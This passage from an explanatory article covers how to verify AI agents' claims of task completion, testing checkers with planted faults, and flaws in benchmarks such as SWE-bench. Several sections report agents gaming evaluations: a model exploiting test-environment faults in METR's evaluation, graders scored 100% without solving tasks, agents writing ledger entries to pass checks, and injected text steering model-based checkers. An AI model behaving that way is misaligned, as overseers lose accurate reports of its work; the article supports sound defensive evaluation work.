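Bi and colleagues also took the 23 cases with a known cause and removed the evidence that supported it. For comparison, they removed the same number of other items:

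| Model | Closed after losing other evidence | Closed after losing the supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained for this task | 93% | 87% |
| The same model after training on investigations | 52% | 26% |

Gemini's decision to close a case therefore depended very little on the evidence for its conclusion. Some closures may have been justified, because other items in the file could have been enough. With only 23 cases, the size of the differences is also uncertain.

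Training made the small model more careful, but it then closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed. A version trained without examples of open cases never left an undetermined case open. Bi and colleagues then trained the model further, rewarding it only for deciding correctly whether to close a case. It closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and left 85% of the others open, but its decisions depended less on the supporting evidence than before.

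The study also measured how often the models presented a suggestion as an established fact, but the result depended heavily on which model judged the answers. GPT-6 Sol found such overstatement in 91% of Gemini's answers, while Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 55%. The number of closed cases doesn't have this problem, because the official reports show which cases should have stayed open.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

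Since a model may close a case without sufficient evidence, the combination rule belongs in an ordinary program. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, built such a program for agents that review records. It has a list of conclusions, from weak to strong, and the combinations of checks that justify each one. For instance, a report of a software vulnerability might be ready for investigation if it has a description and either

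- a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or
- a link to a published advisory.

PRIME fixes these combinations before the first check, so nobody can rewrite them after a check fails. It then records each fact as true, false or unknown and rejects any conclusion that the recorded facts don't justify. If the curator never reviewed the advisory, the program rejects the conclusion for now and prompts the agent to look for the link. It can also run the remaining checks itself when the agent stops early.

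The main test used 480 tasks built from public records on software security, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. An agent could score up to 100 points per task for reaching the strongest justified conclusion, and the best possible average was 59.2.

| Set-up | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the rules and its own check results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
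| The program also refuses unjustified conclusions | 0% | 30.1 |
| It also directs the agent to useful checks | 0% | 45.5 |
| It also runs the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 |

Telling the agent more didn't solve the problem. An agent without the rules reached unjustified conclusions on only 13.0% of tasks, partly because it reached fewer conclusions overall. In 67 cases, the fully informed agent reported a conclusion even though, on every route to that conclusion, a check it had already run had failed.

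Khosravi and Huo explain that the 0% rate is guaranteed on this benchmark, because the program uses the same rules as the grading and every check returns the correct value. In a separate test, where a language model judged some of the facts from text, the rate rose to 4.6%. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement reduced it to 0.8% but also lowered the score slightly.

Wrong rules cause errors too. In another test, a language model wrote rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. A program applied them to 1,999 trials and reached 70 conclusions that an independent tracker didn't support. Of these, 55 involved a type of deadline extension that the rules had left out. The refund checker would make the same kind of error if its condition ignored the restocking fee.

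The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, and newer models may break the rules less often, but the program's guarantee doesn't depend on the model. Simpler programs that refuse unjustified conclusions also reached 0% in the comparison. PRIME's advantage over them is that it finds missing evidence. For the refund, it would query the mail service again before giving up. If the service stayed down, the shop could still report the strongest conclusion the evidence supports: "refund, order and ledger confirmed; email not yet confirmed".

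A correct conclusion can also be unjustified. HESP, another method in the comparison, never reported a false conclusion, but on 11.7% of tasks it reported a conclusion before its recorded checks justified it. An agent that reports an email as sent without checking may also be right, but the shop can't tell its correct reports from its false ones.

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a working system with a similar gate. A worker agent can only propose that a task is complete. A separate verifier, which can't change the work, accepts the proposal only if it meets eleven conditions, which include a structured claim, sufficient evidence, up-to-date information and a clear owner. If anything is missing or ambiguous, the task doesn't count as complete.

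The verifier records one of four outcomes: success, failed, blocked or skipped. A blocked task can still be completed once someone supplies what is missing. "Skipped" covers claims that the verifier has not accepted and that the system has not yet sent anywhere else. Without that label, these claims would be missing from the statistics.

The published results show how the gate keeps its records, but not whether it improves anything. Of 1,800 verifications with a recorded outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) were successes. But nearly all came from tests, drills and similar activity, and 1,762 of the 1,801 records came from a single burst of reporting. Only 17 came from production, and these were 9 successes and 8 blocked tasks. All 8 blocked tasks have the same generic reason recorded, so it's unclear whether the gate stopped unfinished work or held up finished work.

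Nguyen and Tran claim only that the gate makes decisions open to inspection and easier to withhold when evidence is weak. They make no claim about safety, reliability in production or better results, and they didn't compare the system with one that had no gate.

### Deciding whether to go ahead anyway

Some work can continue when the verdict is undetermined. The shop still has to decide what to do next, based on costs as well as evidence.

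Some next steps don't depend on the missing fact. If only the email is unconfirmed, the accountant can still include the refund in the month's figures, because those depend on the payment and the ledger.

Now suppose the ledger is the system that doesn't answer, and the accountant wants to file the figures today. Let *p* be the probability that the entry is correct. Filing with a missing entry costs *L*, and waiting when the entry was correct all along costs *H*:

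| | The entry is correct (probability *p*) | The entry is missing or wrong (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| File today | No cost | *L* |
| Wait | *H* | No cost |

On average, filing costs (1 − *p*) × *L* and waiting costs *p* × *H*. Filing is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *p* × *H*, which means *p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

If correcting a wrong filing costs $2,000 and a needless wait costs $20, the threshold is 2,000 / 2,020, or about 99%. An agent's claim of success that is true 89% of the time, as in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, would fall well below it. If the correction cost only $5, the threshold would be 5 / 25, or 20%, and the same claim would be more than enough.

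The table includes no cost for waiting when the entry is missing. If waiting costs $20 whether or not the entry is missing, the threshold becomes 1 − 20 / 2,000, which is also 99%. The ratio between the two costs matters more here than the exact formula.

The shop should estimate *p* from its own history, for example from earlier cases in which the ledger didn't respond and somebody later found out whether the entry existed. An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Thresholds near 100% need care because telling 99% from 98% takes hundreds of past cases. A shop with only twenty should wait or look for more evidence.

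Looking for evidence is often the best option. With *p* at 95%, filing costs $100 on average and waiting costs $19. If an employee can settle the question with a $3 phone call, the call is cheaper than either.

Whatever the shop decides, the verdict stays undetermined until the evidence arrives. Suppose the shop goes ahead in 1,000 cases with *p* at 99.5%. Each decision is sensible, but about five entries will be missing or wrong. If the shop has marked all 1,000 cases as complete, nobody will look for those five. It should instead record that it went ahead, what estimate it relied on and who authorized the decision, and keep querying the ledger.

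### Keeping undetermined cases from piling up

Strict rules can delay refunds for evidence that nobody needs and send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Employees under pressure may then remove lines from the condition until everything passes. The experiments partly support this concern. PRIME's refusals alone lowered the average score, and GPT-6-Luna left many permitted tasks undone.

A checker that raises too many false alarms is just as harmful. Nguyen and Tran also tested an advisory program that predicted which claims the gate should block. It flagged 518 cases, only 2 of them correctly. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 43 hours to check them all. Nguyen and Tran therefore don't let this program block anything.

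The shop can avoid much of this by deciding in advance which facts are optional, such as the internal note on the order. The checker can report these facts without including them in the verdict. The email is harder to classify. It should be required if the shop has promised customers a written confirmation, but it could reasonably be optional if customers can see their refunds in an app. The shop can change this choice for future refunds, but not for one it has already checked.

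Each required fact also needs a deadline for obtaining the evidence, separate from the deadline for the work. The agent might have ten minutes to send the email, and the checker 24 hours to confirm it. During that time, the checker can repeat its queries while the agent follows the recovery steps for any unanswered request. If the email is still unconfirmed after 24 hours, the case goes to a person. The checker must not mark it complete automatically, because then a long enough outage would make every missing email count as a success.

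That person should be a named employee, since a case that belongs to a whole department can easily go unread. In the system that Nguyen and Tran describe, a blocked task needs both an owner and a next action before it can return to the verifier. For the missing email, the employee could

- ask the mail company for its delivery log,
- ask the customer whether she received the message, or
- let dependent work go ahead and record the reason.

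This list leaves out resending the email as a precaution because the customer might then receive two. The employee also can't make the refund complete by signing a form, since a signature shows that somebody accepted the risk, but not that the email exists.

To make these cases quicker to resolve, the checker should name the missing fact and say why it is missing. "Email unconfirmed: mail service unavailable since 14:05" is more useful to the employee than "blocked" because it shows where to start. Agents can't always be relied on to give this detail, and the small model Bi and colleagues trained named the specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open. But a program that evaluates the condition line by line already has the information.

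Specific reasons also help the shop fix the cause. If the email line accounts for most undetermined refunds, the shop could arrange direct access to delivery logs. Removing the line would also shorten the queue, but the shop would no longer notice missing emails.

### Reporting undetermined cases

Suppose the shop checks 100 refunds and finds 82 complete, 8 not complete and 10 undetermined. The success rate is at least 82%, and could be as high as 92% if all the undetermined refunds turn out to be complete.

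In general, with *c* complete and *u* undetermined cases out of *n*,

*c* / *n* ≤ success rate ≤ (*c* + *u*) / *n*.

Dropping the ten undetermined cases and reporting 82 out of 90, or 91%, assumes that those ten succeeded about as often as the others, which is often doubtful. An outage that prevents anyone from checking whether an email was sent may also have prevented the agent from sending it. If six of the ten failed, the true success rate is 86%.

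Dropping undetermined cases can also make the wrong agent look better. Suppose a second agent completes 85 refunds out of 100, fails on 15 and leaves none undetermined. With undetermined cases dropped, the first agent scores 91% (82 out of 90) and the second scores 85%. With them included, the first agent's rate could be anywhere from 82% to 92%, so the shop can't yet say which agent is better. If the shop dropped these cases when ranking agents, an agent could improve its position by failing in ways that leave no evidence.

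The range from 82% to 92% reflects only the missing evidence in these 100 refunds. A prediction about the next 100 would also have to allow for chance. The shop can narrow the range by investigating the undetermined cases. If there are too many to investigate, it can check a random sample and use the results to estimate the rest. It shouldn't start with the easiest cases, because they may have succeeded more often than the others.

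## Testing the checker and protecting its evidence

Every verdict on the $245 refund depends on the checker, so the checker needs testing too. It can accept failed work, such as a refund of $24.50, or reject good work, such as a correct refund sent by bank transfer. Some papers call the first error a "false positive" and others the second, so *false acceptance* and *false rejection* are clearer names.

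### Why both error rates matter

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outcomes it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right outcomes it rejects. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a checker reviewed 229 retail customer-service runs, of which 92 had the right outcome and 137 the wrong one. It accepted 54 of the wrong outcomes (39%) and rejected 16 of the right ones (17%). Of the 130 runs it accepted, 76 (58%) were right, compared with 40% of all runs.

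The same checker would be much less useful to a shop whose agent seldom fails. If 980 of 1,000 refunds are right, the checker would reject about 170 good refunds and 12 bad ones, and miss the other 8 bad ones. An employee would have to review about 182 rejected refunds to find the 12 bad ones.

A checker that rejects everything has no false acceptances, so one rate alone can make a useless checker look good. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 agent tasks and ran the checkers on 4,993 test cases. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. In the records the researchers analysed, about nine in ten false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. The benchmark's main score therefore adds the percentages of invalid solutions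 rejected and valid solutions accepted, then subtracts 100, so a checker that always returns the same verdict scores 0. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the common harness, with 62.1.

The shop should count "undetermined" verdicts separately, because on a planted fault they are neither acceptances nor detections. A checker that always returned "undetermined" would be useless despite making no errors.

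### Planting faults in the refund

To measure these rates, the shop needs outcomes that it knows to be right or wrong without relying on the checker. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds. The checker must pass the reference solution and an *equivalent*, which differs from the reference in some harmless way. It must fail a run that does nothing and a *near-miss*, which leaves out one step or changes one value.

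For the refund, a tester can create these outcomes in copies of the shop's systems and in the provider's test system:

| Case | What the tester sets up | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | All four effects are right and last for their holding periods | Complete |
| Acceptable alternative | The card refund fails, and a $245 transfer with a matching ledger entry and email replaces it in time | Complete |
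| Nothing done | The agent reports success, but no system has changed by the deadline | Not complete |
| Missing write | The ledger has no entry after its one-hour deadline | Not complete |
| Duplicate | The ledger has two entries for the refund | Not complete |
| Wrong value | The provider shows a refund of $24.50 | Not complete |
| Wrong account | The $245 goes to another customer's payment | Not complete |
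| Unwanted extra change | The agent also closes the customer's second order | Not complete |
| Late reversal | The refund succeeds, then fails on day 20 | Not complete |
| Unavailable system | The mail service doesn't answer | Undetermined |
| Unavailable system and a duplicate | The mail service doesn't answer, and the ledger has two entries | Not complete |

Most faulty cases contain a single fault, so the tester can see whether the right line of the condition caught it. The tester can also delete one line from the checker and run the cases again. If every case still gets its expected verdict, the list needs a case that tests that line.

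A checker can easily mishandle an unavailable system. Yin and colleagues removed all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks from their collection, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Checkers that catch missing or wrong work can still accept duplicates and extra changes. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, planted faults in correct runs of AppWorld and of WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in business software. AppWorld's checks rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work but accepted six harmful duplicates. One task was to request payment from coworkers who owed a share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but the checks also passed a run with four because they matched requests to recipients without counting them. With a count added for each of the two affected kinds of task,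 the checks rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs. WorkArena's check, when called once after submission, accepted all 36 valid runs that filled in a form field the task hadn't mentioned. Abrich read the checkers' code before choosing the faults, so these results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make such errors.

A planted fault can also be harmless. In nine of Abrich's WorkArena runs, the omitted field already had the right value by default, so the check correctly accepted those runs. The tester therefore has to inspect the final state separately before counting an acceptance as an error.

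Someone other than the checker's author should also write test cases for it. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query. The model's own test solution also left out that query, and the finished checker rejected all nine valid solutions. *DeployBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by testing each of its 51 checkers on a correct result that someone built independently.

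Planted faults can't fully replace human review. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) found that a model-based judge can do well on planted faults and poorly on human-labelled cases, or the reverse. It also found that people still have to look for false alarms.

### How little a perfect score proves

EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results in the tests with independently specified targets. To see what such a score proves, suppose that a checker accepts each wrong result with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of no false acceptances in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

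(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 117, the bound is about 2.5%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of a perfect score would have been less than 5%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

However, Zhang and colleagues ran 39 distinct cases three times each. If a repetition always gives the same verdict as the first run, it adds no information, and *n* is 39. The 39 cases also come from only 12 tasks. If all the faults in a task stood or fell together, *n* would be 12:

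| What counts as an independent trial | *n* | 95% upper bound on false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 117 | 2.5% |
| Each combination of task and fault | 39 | 7.4% |
| Each task | 12 | 22.1% |

Related cases tend to get the same verdict. Abrich grouped runs by task template and fault type, and in 107 of 109 groups every run had the same verdict. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) warns that its 7,513 trials per platform reuse only 24 cases, so tiny error probabilities calculated from the trials would overstate the evidence.

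All three bounds also assume that the trials are a random sample of the faults that occur in use. Planted faults are not a random sample, because somebody chose them. A checker could catch every fault on the refund list and still miss one that nobody thought of, such as a refund in the wrong currency. The bounds also don't cover false rejections, which have to be measured on a separate set of good outcomes.

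Even under ideal sampling, the shop would need to test 299 distinct faults without a miss to conclude that the false acceptance rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. Repeating cases can still reveal unstable verdicts from a model-based checker. Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave the judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, identical input twice for each of 500 tasks, and its verdict changed on 72 of them.

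### Graders that were wrong

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks in which an agent fixes a problem in a real software project and hidden tests check whether the fix works. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 problems, each of which three engineers had reviewed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those problems (27.6%), which the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the task left open. For example, one test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

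The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a model often failed. At least 16.4% of the full set of 500 is faulty (82 problems), and the share could be higher because the other 362 weren't audited. Auditing failed problems is also a good way to find false rejections but a poor way to find false acceptances, because models usually pass problems with lax tests.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After investigation by agents, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable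 tasks, a narrower category than broken ones, at 15 to 24%.

This second audit also looked for tests that were too lax. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, the agent review in only 4.1%. The best reported pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers', even if it passed every sound one. A pass on a broken task may still be a good fix, but you can't tell from the score.

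Customer-service graders have similar gaps. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the grader of τ²-bench on 146 airline and banking tasks. It accepted at least one near-miss on 33 tasks, and on those it caught an average of only 53% of near-misses. The reference solution for 24 other tasks, all airline tasks, leaves the database unchanged, so the database comparison can't distinguish a correct run from one that does nothing. The airline success rate in Advani's data may therefore be somewhat too high.

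A checker's result can also depend on a decision about what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a human if the model succeeds at it half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. METR calculated the result in three ways:

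| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. The interval is so wide when the attempts are left out because that removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The shop should likewise decide in advance how to score a refund case that an agent closes by breaking a rule, because its success rate could otherwise depend on who writes the report.

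### How evidence can mislead a checker

A checker with correct rules can still reach a wrong verdict if its evidence is bad. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive, because an agent trained on a checker's verdicts may learn to do whatever earns a pass.

An agent can change what the checker measures. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any task, because the graders relied on results from an environment that the submitted work could alter. Evidence can also disappear by accident. WorkArena's page sets a warning when somebody changes an unrelated field, but submitting the form loads a new page and usually erases the warning before the final check.

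An agent can also supply the evidence used to check its own work. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two model-based checkers on 30 collections of evidence about computer networks, 6 sound and 24 faulty. There were four kinds of fault, including outdated snapshots and monitoring summaries presented as raw data from a device. Both checkers accepted all 30 collections. A simple program written to detect the four kinds of fault judged all 30 correctly. That isn't surprising, since the faults were known when the program was written, and both models were small. But the result supports using fixed rules to check the age and origin of evidence.

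Sometimes the checker measures a *proxy*, something that usually accompanies the real goal. Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined one grader that compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". Similarly, a refund checker that compares only the day's total refunds with the ledger would miss a refund to the wrong person.

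A model-based checker reads both its instructions and the evidence as text, so it can mistake wording in a customer's note, an email or a web page for an instruction, for example about which verdict to give. Zhu and Cai warn that such text can redirect an agent that operates a computer, and a checker that reads the same pages is exposed to the same risk.

### Defences and their limits

Separate read-only credentials stop the agent from interfering with the checker's queries, but they don't help if the agent can write to the system of record. If the agent can edit ledger entries freely, the checker may confirm an entry that the agent wrote to pass the check.

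If the condition is set in advance, nobody can lower the standard after seeing the result. But the condition may be wrong, as the SWE-bench tests were, so the shop also needs a way to correct it for later refunds.

**Records the agent can't edit** show what happened even if the agent later changes or deletes data. The shop can send copies of each request and reply to a log that the agent's account can't reach, though the log will miss anything that bypasses it. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same access covered both the main data and the recovery data, so a backup under the agent's own account offers little protection.

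**Tying evidence to one object and one execution** keeps an old success from being mistaken for a new one. Jarmak recommends linking each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the checker and the environment. For the refund, the record would include payment P-3307, the refund's identifier, the agent's run, the time the checker read the refund and the live system it read from. These details show which refund the checker read, but not that the provider's data was correct.

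A second source can reveal an error in the first. Before treating a $24,500 refund as complete, the shop could compare the provider's refund record with its own bank statement. Two pages that draw on the same provider database would count as one source, because both would repeat any error in it.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues rely on the stored data when it conflicts with the agent's account. In one version of a banking run, the agent asked about the customer's identity, but the database had no record of the required verification. A checker that relied on the conversation accepted the run, while one that gave priority to the database rejected it. A checker still needs the transcript to confirm facts that exist only in conversation, such as the customer's consent.

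When a model reads text that may contain instructions, asking it only narrow questions and having an ordinary program calculate the verdict also limit what it could do if misled. The model could still answer a question wrongly, so its answer alone shouldn't release a payment.

### Which tasks justify an independent check

A check is worth its cost when the errors it catches would cost more than the check and its false alarms. Let *q* be the share of wrong outcomes, *d* the share of those the check catches, *L* the cost of a missed error, *c* the cost of the check, *r* its false rejection rate and *H* the cost of handling a false alarm. The check pays off if

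*q* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *H*.

Suppose 1% of a shop's refunds are wrong, a checking program catches 90% of these, and each missed error costs $50. The program then saves an average of 45 cents per refund. If it costs one cent per refund to run and wrongly rejects 1% of good refunds, each of which takes $3 of an employee's time, its total cost is about 4 cents per refund, so the shop should check every refund with it.

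Paying an employee $3 to review each refund as well is harder to justify, because only about 0.1% of the refunds that pass the program are still wrong. If the employee also catches 90% of errors, the review saves less than 5 cents per refund. For refunds where an error costs $5,000, it would save about $4.50, which is more than the review costs, provided the employee doesn't miss the same errors as the program. (All these figures are illustrative.) The review is easier to justify for actions the shop can't reverse, since *L* is higher.

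### Finding drift by sampling finished work

A checker can become inaccurate within months because the provider adds a status, the returns policy changes or a new agent makes different mistakes. The shop should rerun its planted faults after every known change. It also has to sample finished refunds and have someone check them against the original records to find changes nobody told it about.

The sample must include refunds the checker accepted, because wrongly accepted refunds trigger no alarm. If 1% of accepted refunds are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

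Random samples also contain few errors to test the checker on. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 items has only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The shop can instead sample more heavily where it expects problems, then weight each group's results by how common that group is. Suppose 95% of accepted refunds are routine and 5% involve expired cards, and a reviewer checks 200 of each. If one routine refund and ten expired-card refunds are wrong, the raw error rate is 11 out of 400, or 2.75%. The weighted rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.7%.

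The shop should add each error the reviewer finds to the planted-fault list. It should then use fresh refunds to estimate the checker's error rate, because a checker corrected for a particular case will get that case right.
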